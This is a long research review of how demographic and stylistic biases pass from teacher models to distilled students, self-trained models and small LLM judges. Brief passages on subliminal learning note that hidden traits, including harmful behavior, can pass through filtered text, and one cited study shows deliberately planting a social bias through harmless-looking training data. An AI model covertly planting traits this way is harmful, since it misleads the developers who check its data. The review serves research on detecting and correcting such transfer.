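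Many of the teachers in this comparison had special training to avoid shortcuts, and their students often lost part of the benefit. This could matter for hiring because a small student might learn to grade résumés from a commercial model but lose some of the bias correction that makes that model treat names equally.

### The results together

*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares three speech recognizers with their distilled students. The students had narrower gaps between demographic groups in 21 of 27 settings, and most of the exceptions came from one pair of models. The paper summarizes fairness as the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group, a ratio that can fall even when transcripts get worse for everyone. For example, if error rates rise from 5 and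 10 percent to 8 and 14 percent, the ratio drops from 2 to 1.75, but the difference grows from 5 to 6 percentage points.

*BiasIG* (2026) tested image generators. Three distilled versions of the generator SDXL had worse scores for social bias than SDXL itself.

In the table, "reduced" means a smaller bias than the control student's or, where there was no control, than the teacher's.

| Experiment | Student's task | What the researchers measured | Control student | Result |
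|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha and colleagues | Guessing gender from faces | Accuracy by race | Yes | Inherited |
| Ahn and colleagues | Predicting hidden words | Gender associations | Partial | Inherited on average, amplification unclear |
| Hessenthaler and colleagues | Comparing sentences | Associations and stereotyped answers | No | Often amplified, mostly reduced in the smallest students |
| Leteno and colleagues | Guessing occupations from biographies | Internal representations and predictions by gender | No | Unclear |
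| Mohammadshahi and Ioannou | Detecting smiles and toxic posts | Verdicts and errors by group | Yes | Reduced |
| *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* | Classifying photographs and sentence pairs | Reliance on shortcuts | Yes | Amplified on average |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Transcribing speech | Errors by group | No | Mostly reduced |
| *BiasIG* | Generating images | Social bias in the images | No | Amplified |

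### Why the results differ

Differences between the control students, which were trained without a teacher, best explain why Ojha and colleagues and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou reached conflicting results. In both studies, distillation moved the student away from the control and toward the teacher. This made the student less fair in the face experiment, where the control was fair and the teacher wasn't, and fairer in the temperature experiments, where the teacher was fairer than the control. For smiling faces at a temperature of 5, the student's EOD was almost exactly halfway between the control's and the teacher's. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) reports a similar effect from mixing teachers. A student that copied both a biased audio model and a gender-neutral version of it scored 0.23, between the biased model's 0.40 and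 the neutral version's 0.10.

Amplification doesn't fit this pattern, because a student whose bias falls between the control's and the teacher's can be more biased than the teacher only if the control is too. This may explain the amplification Hessenthaler and colleagues found, but they had no control to check it against. In the image tests with shortcuts, the distilled students had larger gaps on average than both the teachers and the controls. Copying the teacher must therefore have widened the gaps, and the student's limited capacity is a plausible cause. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, likewise suggest that small students favor the patterns that dominate their training data.

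Studies disagree on how a student's capacity affects its bias. Ahn and colleagues found more bias in students with fewer layers, while Hessenthaler and colleagues found that bias peaked at 4 layers. The two teams trained their students on different tasks, and some of Hessenthaler and colleagues' students were so small that they did the task badly.

Temperature explains less of the disagreement. Hessenthaler and colleagues used temperatures of 4 or 8 and found students more biased than their teachers, while Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's students were fairer than the control at those temperatures. These results are compatible, because a student can be fairer than the control but less fair than the teacher. In Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's experiments, the student's EOD on posts that mention race stayed above the teacher's at every temperature from 1 to 9.

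The measures also differ in how closely they relate to judging people. An association between men's names and mathematics need not affect how a model judges people, and a model can be less accurate for one racial group without giving that group lower scores. Hessenthaler and colleagues' sentence pairs come closest to matched pairs because they change only the gendered word, but they describe an imaginary physician buying a car and don't involve judging the physician.

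### What carries over to students trained on text

A student's group gap probably moves toward its teacher's with other kinds of labels too, because the movement comes from imitation. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the two gaps can't differ by more than the sum of the student's average imitation errors for the two groups. A company should therefore compare the teacher with a control student before distilling, to see whether imitation is likely to help or hurt.

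The findings about temperature don't apply directly to commercial models. Their temperature setting controls how randomly they choose words, and it doesn't attach probabilities to a written verdict. Engineers can recover some of the information in those probabilities by asking for the same verdict many times. If the teacher passes Claire in 67 of 100 attempts and Latoya in 60, those shares approximate the soft labels, including the effect of the name.

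The findings about size are a reason for caution, because the size gap between a commercial model and a student with 0.4 billion parameters is probably far larger than any in these experiments. But a pretrained student may copy a much larger teacher better than the randomly initialized students that Hessenthaler and colleagues trained.

Two recent papers suggest that students trained on written reasoning can lose a correction for bias. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that 10.5 percent of distilled students' responses to harmless prompts were stereotyped, compared with 4.9 percent for instruction-tuned models. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that distilled models with 7 to 8 billion parameters associated people with crime to about the same degree as far smaller models with less safety training. Its explanation is that distillation brought back a bias that larger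 models had learned to suppress. But neither comparison included a control student, and some distilled students, such as DeepSeek's, may never have had the correction to lose.

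## Training on text that a biased model wrote

Most students in the experiments above copied a teacher's probabilities. Real biographies and résumés are often scarce or private, so engineers may also have a model write the student's training cases. The student can then learn from how the model describes people, even if the model never scores anyone.

### Model-written biographies

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how such text affects a model's judgments. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies from the web that records each person's gender and occupation. Their 3,600 training examples covered architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers, and the real biographies included equal numbers of men and women. The student learned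 to name the occupation from a biography. Model-written biographies made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the training data, and the student trained on none served as a control.

The researchers used six kinds of prompt to produce biased biographies:

| What the prompt reveals | One person | Two people, of whom the model describes "the outstanding one" |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | A female professor | A man and a woman who are dentists at the same clinic |
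| Gender, age and culture | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture | Two colleagues with stated ages, genders and cultures |
| Only a name | Someone called João | Two colleagues with names |

A seventh, "neutral" prompt gave only the occupation. None of the prompts included an instruction to stereotype, so any stereotype in a biography came from how the model filled in the details.

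After training, each student took three tests. It named the occupations in 1,800 other real biographies. It recommended salaries for real people based on their biographies. It also chose whom to hire from eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of four cultures, after being told that all the candidates had similar qualifications.

With Llama 3.1 8B, training on model-written text raised accuracy on men's biographies and lowered it on women's, across all the prompt types and amounts of text tested. Recommended salaries rose for both genders but more for men, which widened the pay gap except when the prompt compared two people by name alone. In hiring, the student chose candidates with Spanish names more often, especially men, and candidates with Arabic names less often. The paper shows most of these results only in graphs, so their direction is clearer than their size.

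The student was trained only to name occupations and saw no salaries or hiring decisions in this training, yet its answers about pay and hiring changed too. An engineer who tested it only on occupations would have missed this.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model-written text strengthened a focus on men that Llama had acquired in pretraining, but the numbers of men and women in that text don't fit this explanation well. Given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six occupations, including professor and software engineer. If these numbers determined accuracy, it should have improved on women's biographies. Perhaps Llama describes women in different occupations too similarly for a student to tell them apart, but the researchers didn't test this.

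In a parallel experiment on culture, Llama answered survey questions as a person from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. Student models trained on these answers became worse at detecting insults, misogyny and other prejudice. When 10 or 20 percent of their training data was model-written, they became better at less closely related tasks such as detecting spam. Their stories about characters with Arabic names contained more negative adjectives when the share was 20 or 50 percent, while stories about characters with Spanish names contained fewer.

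### The direction of the change

The gender results reversed in GPT-4o-mini. The researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with model-written ones. After training on this mix, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and it hired fewer men. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters moved in men's favor, as Llama had, and their pay gap generally widened with model size. One of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output moved in women's favor.

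Li and colleagues suspect that post-training had taught GPT-4o-mini to favor women and that training on its own text reinforced this preference. The audit by Gao and colleagues is consistent with this, since GPT-4o-mini called back women more often than men. But Llama 3.1 8B also slightly favored women in that audit, and it shifted toward men in Li and colleagues' study. So a callback audit of the model that writes the training text may not predict which group a student will come to favor.

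These experiments are limited as evidence about distillation because the model-written text came mainly from the student's own starting model. Li and colleagues left training on another model's text to future work. Their results show that training on its own writing can change how a model judges people, but not that a student takes over the stereotypes of a separate teacher. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the student also trained on half as many balanced, human-written biographies, which could account for some of the change.

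### Three remedies

The simplest remedy puts a warning, "The following text may contain bias", in front of each model-written example. The second masks words that reveal a person's group. It replaces names with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". The third adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi(x,y)]\,\big\|^2$$

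Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the student's internal vector for a question and its answer. The term penalizes the student when the average vector for real text differs from the average for model-written text.

All three remedies reduced the drop in accuracy on women's biographies. The warning generally worked best for naming occupations, and the extra loss term worked best for hiring and salaries. Masking was the least effective against gender bias. A biography that no longer says "she" may still mention a women's college or a network for mothers in engineering.

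None of the remedies was reliable. The warning sometimes made the bias worse when the text came from a direct comparison of a man and a woman, perhaps because it drew attention to the contrast. The loss term worked poorly against some kinds of bias when half the data was model-written. It also compares only overall averages. If model-written text shifts women's vectors in one direction and men's equally far in the other, the averages still match and the term is zero. With GPT-4o-mini, where men were the disadvantaged group, masking raised men's salaries and hiring rates but left a gap.

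### Five rounds of a model's own text

Text from one model can end up in the training data of the next, and a small bias might then grow with each generation. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating their procedure with data that was half model-written. Over several rounds, Llama's recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and its accuracy at naming occupations fell for both.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked a gender gap more closely. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 real biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the openings of real biographies, so it wrote about half of each text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies, given three real examples.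 They ran each version twice, once training the same model further in every round and once restarting from an earlier checkpoint, so that only the text carried over from one round to the next.

To measure bias, they had the model choose between a person's real occupation and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They then compared its accuracy on men and women:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\big(a_{c,\text{men}} - a_{c,\text{women}}\big)^2}$$

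Here $a_{c,\text{men}}$ is the percentage of men in occupation $c$ whom the model classified correctly. The table gives this gap, followed in parentheses by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued openings, same model | 13.2 (42) | 15.8 (42) | 15.4 (40) | 15.9 (36) | 20.4 (34) | 19.4 (32) |
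| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 (42) | 16.4 (41) | 18.8 (39) | 15.6 (29) | 13.9 (27) | 13.5 (25) |
| Continued openings, restarted | 13.2 (42) | 17.5 (42) | 17.4 (40) | 14.2 (40) | 18.3 (39) | 17.9 (39) |
| Whole biographies, restarted | 13.2 (42) | 16.4 (41) | 16.4 (41) | 18.2 (40) | 19.7 (39) | 18.9 (37) |
| Human-written only, same model | 13.2 (42) | 12.6 (40) | 11.3 (38) | 12.4 (36) | 12.6 (35) | not given |

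Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before there are strong signs of general decline. The first-round results support this conclusion. In all four settings with model-written text, the gap grew by about 3 to 4 points while the knowledge score fell by less than 2. The model trained only on human-written text provides even stronger evidence. Its knowledge score dropped from 42 to 35, but its gap stayed below the starting level of 13.2, so general decline alone can't explain the wider gaps.

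The later rounds are less convincing. In the first setting, the gap reached 19.38, but by then the knowledge score had fallen by 10 points, which any developer would notice. The researchers also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model can easily predict its own writing. In the second setting, the gap returned to 13.45, almost where it began. This is a sign of a broken model rather than a fairer one, because the knowledge score was then 24.63, no better than guessing among four options.

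Some of the errors behind the gap follow familiar stereotypes. In the first setting, when the model chose between attorney and paralegal, it recognized male attorneys more often than female ones, and the difference grew from 20 to 49 points. When it chose between nurse and physician, it recognized female nurses more often than male ones, and the difference grew from 9 to 43 points. Attorneys, nurses and pastors together account for more than half of the sum of squares in the final round.

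Other changes look random. The difference for fashion and art models went from 21 points in women's favor to 24 in men's favor in a single round. Because the formula squares each difference, random swings in either direction also make the gap larger. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. A model this small may also behave differently from the student models that companies use.

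### Traits that stay level or fade

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that training on a predecessor's output is usually idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, cynicism about people or a superstitious belief in luck. They then produced a series of models, each starting from the original model and trained on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

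The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth round or later. This happened in 12 of the 270 runs in which models wrote documents, and was also rare when they answered users' questions. Amplification depended on small details. The belief in luck grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but nearly vanished when there were 26. When the researchers repeated a run that had shown amplification, using new random seeds, the trait usually did not grow. When amplification did occur, the text generally became incoherent, and one model's answers were eventually little more than lucky emojis.

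The exception was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer more likely and another less likely. In each round, the researchers trained the latest model to prefer its own answers to the original model's. Traits then grew reliably, and the answers often stayed fairly coherent. The growth almost always disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

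None of the seven traits was a demographic bias, and a rise of 6 points, like the one in the gender gap, would not have counted as amplification. The scales differ too, so the thresholds can't settle the disagreement between the two papers. A more useful difference is where each round starts. Suppose each new model starts with a gap of $b$ and moves a share $w$ of the way toward its predecessor's gap, $g_n$. Suppose also that model-written text adds a fixed exaggeration, $d$:

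$$g_{n+1} = b + w\,(g_n - b) + d$$

In most of Roe and colleagues' experiments, the starting model has little or none of the trait. If $d$ is zero, the trait stays level when $w = 1$ and fades when $w$ is smaller. In contrast, the starting model already has a gender gap. With $b = 13$, $w = 0.2$ and $d = 3.5$, the gap grows to 16.5 in the first round and 17.2 in the second, then levels off at about 17.4. Similarly, the gap in the restarted models that continued real openings rose once and then fluctuated. If training instead continues from the latest model, $b$ rises every round and the exaggeration can accumulate.

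An exaggeration like $d$ could come from the way models choose words. Proskurina and colleagues sampled text at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favors likely words. A model that assigns two options 60 and 40 percent then picks the first about 61 percent of the time. If each new model learned the previous model's output frequencies exactly, the first option's share would reach 67 percent after five rounds. The exaggeration grows much faster when a student always gives the likelier verdict.

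On this account, a company that retrains a résumé scorer on its own output every year takes less risk if it restarts from the original pretrained model each time. Restarting doesn't prevent the first increase in bias or remove bias the original model already has.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In the experiments on biographies, the training text describes people, so a student can learn a stereotype from its content. In April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* that students can also learn traits from text that never mentions them, which they call subliminal learning. They had a teacher with a preference for owls continue lists of numbers, and they filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student trained on the numbers then named owls as its favorite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from a copy of the teacher without that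 preference. The effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning, and it could pass on harmful behavior.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and reproduced the finding. They also tested other traits and models, and found that preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. When the teacher's favorite was Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control.

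The effect varied by animal and by model. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers biased toward those animals. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Where the effect did occur, inspecting the data would have done little to reveal the teacher's bias. In one test, a simple classifier trained to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from a control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

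### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start out identical. Suppose that training then changes the teacher's weights slightly, by $\Delta_T$. A student with the original weights takes one small step toward copying the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. If the student reduces squared error, its step is approximately

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

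Here $J$ describes how each weight affects the outputs on those inputs, and $\eta$ is the step size. The second formula compares the directions of the two changes. The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly toward that change whenever the change affects the outputs being copied. If the weight changes that make a teacher favor owls also slightly alter the numbers it generates, a student that copies those numbers moves a little toward favoring owls.

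The guarantee covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that later steps may move the student in a different direction once its weights are far from the shared start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and has three extra, meaningless outputs. The student copied only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, and then recognized 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent by chance.

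About 78 percent of the student's training steps pointed at least slightly toward recognizing digits, though the average alignment was tiny. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed that way, digit accuracy fell to chance. The student still learned to copy the extra outputs just as well, so good performance on this intended task did not show whether the trait had transferred.

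A teacher and student do not strictly need to share starting weights for a preference to transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on numbers generated by teacher models, varying how teacher and student differed. When the two were the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase over a matched control was 35.3 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19 percent of students beat every control, and the median increase was only 0.8 points.

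*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. Another model represents cats differently, so training on the same text doesn't shift its activations the same way. This also helps explain why some traits don't pass to the student. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the corresponding direction to the model by hand didn't change its favorite animal, and neither did training on numbers the teacher wrote.

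The signal in any one example is weak. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored how much more probable each list of numbers became when the model had the biased instruction. These scores correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the immediate effect of training on a list. Over 200 training steps, the average score of a group of lists correlated much more strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with the student's movement in the trait's direction. A reviewer therefore can't count on finding a few bad examples to delete.

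### Deleting group words from rationales

Deleting names, pronouns and other group words from a teacher's rationales before training would often do little to keep stereotypes out of the student. The warm and cool rationales for the two bookkeepers, for example, contain no names, but a student trained on résumés that still include the names Claire and Latoya can learn which name goes with the warmer wording. Deleting the words also leaves the teacher's scores unchanged, including any gap between groups.

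Deleting names from the résumés as well would break that link, but the student could still learn to associate less warm wording or lower scores with a dialect or a hobby. Masking was the weakest remedy for gender bias in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably for similar reasons.

Subliminal learning adds a risk that depends on whether the teacher and student started as the same model. Suppose a company trains a copy of an open model on its past hiring decisions, has that copy write rationales, deletes the group words, and trains a fresh copy on the remaining text. Because the two copies share a starting point, a preference for men that the teacher learned from the hiring decisions could pass to the student through harmless-looking sentences. If the teacher were instead an unmodified copy with a neutral prompt, it would have no extra bias to pass on this way, because the student would already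 have the same biases.

This hidden route is probably much weaker when a large commercial model teaches a small open model from a different family, but most of the evidence for that comes from studies using lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Rationales are also ordinary text and can carry far more meaning than numbers.

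One of Tang and colleagues' experiments was similar to deleting group words. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and the researchers removed the names of ten animals from the loss. This greatly weakened the transfer of the teacher's preference for bears but didn't eliminate it. The researchers couldn't rule out that related words still carried some of the preference.

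Rewriting the rationales might remove more of the bias than deleting words does, though the evidence is mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Liu and colleagues cite another in which transfer between copies of the same model persisted after rewriting. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. A paraphrase that kept the teacher's habit of calling some applicants "capable" and others "adequate" would preserve a similar pattern of word frequencies.

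Most of these teachers had strong, artificial preferences, and none of the experiments used rationales about job applicants. The gaps that recent models show between names are much subtler than the preference created by telling a model to think about owls all the time. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does, however, show that someone could deliberately plant a social bias in a model through training text that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some of a teacher's wording habits also passed to students through an unrelated task. That paper concludes that checking the training data may not be enough, and that developers should also test the student after training.

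## Small judge models trained on a larger judge's verdicts

Chatbot developers often have a large model such as GPT-4 compare thousands of answers and decide which are better. This is expensive, so researchers train small open models on the large model's verdicts and written feedback and use the small models as judges instead. LinkedIn built its distilled search evaluator in much the same way.

Of the models tested so far, these small judges are the most similar to a student model that screens applicants, since both learn from a teacher's reasons and verdicts. But the small judges grade chatbot answers, so experiments on them can show how a student picks up a preference for a kind of writing, not how it picks up a judgment about a group of people.

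### Students that favor their teacher's writing

Many language models prefer their own writing to other text of similar quality. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a student learns this preference from its teacher. They call the result teacher preference bias:

$$P(y_s = y_{tg}) \gg P(y_{gt} = y_{tg})$$

Here $y_s$ is the answer the student picks, $y_{tg}$ is the answer the teacher wrote, and $y_{gt}$ is the better answer. The student is biased if it picks the teacher's answer much more often than that answer is better.

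The researchers trained Mistral 7B on pairs of answers from two public collections, with verdicts and feedback from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They then tested it on pairs in which another model wrote the better answer and GPT-4 wrote a deliberately worse one that, for instance, went off topic or included factual errors. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Teacher and training cases | AutoJ: agreement with people | AutoJ: correct on GPT-4's bad answers | Preference Collection: agreement with people | Preference Collection: correct on GPT-4's bad answers |
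|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all cases | 69.5% | 26.9% | 68.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, all cases | 70.0% | 18.2% | 73.4% | 25.3% |
| GPT-3.5, only cases with matching verdicts | 71.2% | 23.0% | 69.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4, only cases with matching verdicts | 72.8% | 18.0% | 72.5% | 24.7% |

Models trained on GPT-4's judgments agreed with people more often on ordinary pairs, but they also chose GPT-4's bad answers more often. Mistral already tended to choose these answers before training, when it was right 32.2 percent of the time. Training on GPT-4's AutoJ judgments lowered its accuracy by 14 points, and training on GPT-3.5's lowered it by 5, so part of the drop doesn't depend on having GPT-4 as the teacher.

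In the last two rows, both teachers had given the same verdicts, so the students differed only in the written feedback they learned from. GPT-4's students still did worse on the bad answers, by 5 points with AutoJ and 7 with the Preference Collection. A teacher's written feedback can therefore pass on a preference that its verdicts don't explain. Liu and colleagues report that the difference is smaller with feedback alone than with verdicts and feedback together, but this is true only of AutoJ.

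GPT-4's feedback often praised depth, citations and rich information, which are typical of its own answers. One of its students praised an answer's vividness and depth but missed that it was off topic. This student may have learned to favor elaborate writing by any author, but GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers, so the test can't distinguish that from a preference for GPT-4's writing. The researchers also don't report how well GPT-4 judged these pairs, so it's unclear whether the student exaggerated its teacher's preference.

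### Correcting the training data with another model

The researchers' remedy, AGDe-Judge, uses a cheaper "assistant" model that doesn't share GPT-4's preference for its own answers. The method has three stages:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher. The researchers use the pairs on which the two agree to train an auxiliary model with direct preference optimization. This model then scores how clearly one answer beats the other in every pair, and the researchers discard pairs with a small margin.
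2. The assistant lists severe flaws in both answers, then rewrites the teacher's feedback to take account of them.
3. The student trains on the remaining verdicts and the rewritten feedback.

The margin in the first stage is

$$t = \log\frac{M_i(r_y \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_y \mid q)} - \log\frac{M_i(r_{1-y} \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_{1-y} \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r_y$ is the answer labeled better and $r_{1-y}$ is the other answer. $M_{\text{ref}}$ gives an answer's probability before the auxiliary model's training, and $M_i$ gives it after. The margin is large if training made $r_y$ much more probable relative to $r_{1-y}$.

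| Mistral's training (GPT-3.5 as assistant) | Agreement with people (Arena-Human) | Correct on GPT-4's bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4's verdicts and feedback | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| With filtered verdicts only | 59.3% | 27.4% |
| With rewritten feedback only | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| With both | 59.8% | 39.1% |

Rewriting the feedback reduced the bias more than filtering the verdicts did. Listing the flaws helped, because the figure was only 32.0 percent when the assistant just rephrased GPT-4's feedback. But even the best student preferred GPT-4's deliberately bad answer about six times in ten.

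The result also depends heavily on the margin cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, the student was right 39.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent at 0 and 23.9 percent at 10. When a small Qwen model was the assistant, the full method reached 37.3 percent, barely above the 36.0 percent for a student trained on Qwen's judgments alone. The method's main advantage over switching teachers was better agreement with people on most of the ordinary tests.

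A company could try the same approach on applicants, but it would need an assistant without the teacher's stereotype. Finding one could be difficult when the stereotype is about dialect, since all 19 models in Törnberg's audit rated speakers of African American English less hireable. If both models penalized the dialect, they would agree on the biased verdicts, and the filter would keep those verdicts.

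### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reversed the roles, so the student writes and the large model judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The large models then judged which students answered new questions better.

In one test, GPT-4o preferred its own student's answers to those of Gemini's student 55.1 percent of the time. Gemini judged the same answers and preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8 percent of the time. The preference leakage score summarizes such disagreements:

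$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

$\text{WR}(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, and $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ is the average of the win rates that judges $i$ and $j$ give that student. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95 percent and Gemini's averages 54.05 percent. Each judge gives its own student a win rate 9.15 points above that student's average, so the score is 18.4 percent.

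The score doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased. When three people rated answers to 100 of the questions, their ratings showed that Gemini favored its own students the most and Llama favored its own the least. Some pairs of judges showed almost no leakage. With Mistral students, the average score was −0.1 percent for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama, and −3.5 percent for the pair of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

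The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text:

| Source of the student's training text | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A Mistral model trained on the judge's text, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A Mistral model trained on the judge's text, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
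| A model from a newer series of the judge's family (such as GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge) | 2.8% |

A judge's preferred style can thus pass through an intermediate model, like the ones LinkedIn uses between its largest teacher and its smallest students. Much less of it passed on when the large model supplied only verdicts on pairs of other models' answers: the average leakage score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent when the student copied the large model's own text. The score also rose with the share of model-written text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

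Smaller students generally had higher scores. A Llama student with 1 billion parameters averaged 26.8 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for one with 8 billion. Qwen3 students averaged 31.8 percent at 0.6 billion and 25.6 percent at 14 billion. Qwen2.5 fit the pattern less well, as its score peaked at 3 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur often, such as format. Another possible explanation is that small students' answers differ less in substance, which would leave the judge with little besides style to compare.

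The judges did no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, but a simple classifier told the three students apart 82.4 percent of the time, so each student had a recognizable style. Rewriting the answers to remove style cues roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. A judge can evidently favor a style without being able to identify its source.

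### Questions without a right answer

Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on programming and writing, which the researchers call subjective because they allow many good answers. It was also weaker in verdicts based on completeness than in those based on fairness. One sentence in the paper says that objective questions show more leakage, but this contradicts the paper's results and appears to be a slip.

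The likely reason is that style matters most when little else separates two answers. Suppose a judge adds 3 points to answers in its preferred style, and the difference in quality between two answers is normally distributed around zero. In mathematics, where one answer is often right and the other wrong, the standard deviation might be 30 points. An answer in the preferred style then beats one in another style about 54 percent of the time. If the answers are cover letters and the standard deviation is 5 points, it wins about 73 percent of the time.

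Many judgments about people, like those about the cover letters, have no correct answer. A teacher's style preferences should therefore affect scores for required qualifications less than scores for potential, communication or cultural fit. A student trained on the latter would have more bias to learn.

### Polish over substance

Small judges also tend to favor polished writing, a bias that may not come from their teachers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four trained judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the LLMBar benchmark, whose adversarial tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that reads better. The trained judges were right 17 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the judge and the test, while GPT-4 was right 64 to 77 percent.

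On tests that resembled their training data, the same judges did about as well as GPT-4. JudgeLM, which was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, scored 82.4 percent on its own test, compared with 84.2 percent for GPT-4. Checking only this kind of agreement would not have revealed the problem.

JudgeLM relied more than its teacher did on how polished an answer was. This looks like amplification, but the study has no control student. Huang and colleagues suspect pretraining is the cause, because a model that learns to write fluently may also learn to prefer fluent writing. In support, they report that a judge they trained from DeBERTa, an older kind of model that doesn't generate text, beat the other four judges on every adversarial test. Weak reading comprehension may also contribute, since checking whether an answer follows an instruction is harder than noticing that it is well written.

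The trained judges also responded little to new instructions. One judge, Auto-J, was 58.3 percent accurate at detecting invented facts when its prompt asked about facts, and 59.6 percent accurate with its usual prompt. If an employer tells a distilled student to ignore writing style, the instruction may have no effect.

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on newer trained judges. Large models do well on LLMBar when they reason first. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude was right 87 percent of the time, though four of the models tested favored formatted text more than people do. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an overall score of 10.2, compared with 35.2 for GPT-3.5. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters remained highly susceptible to several of these biases.

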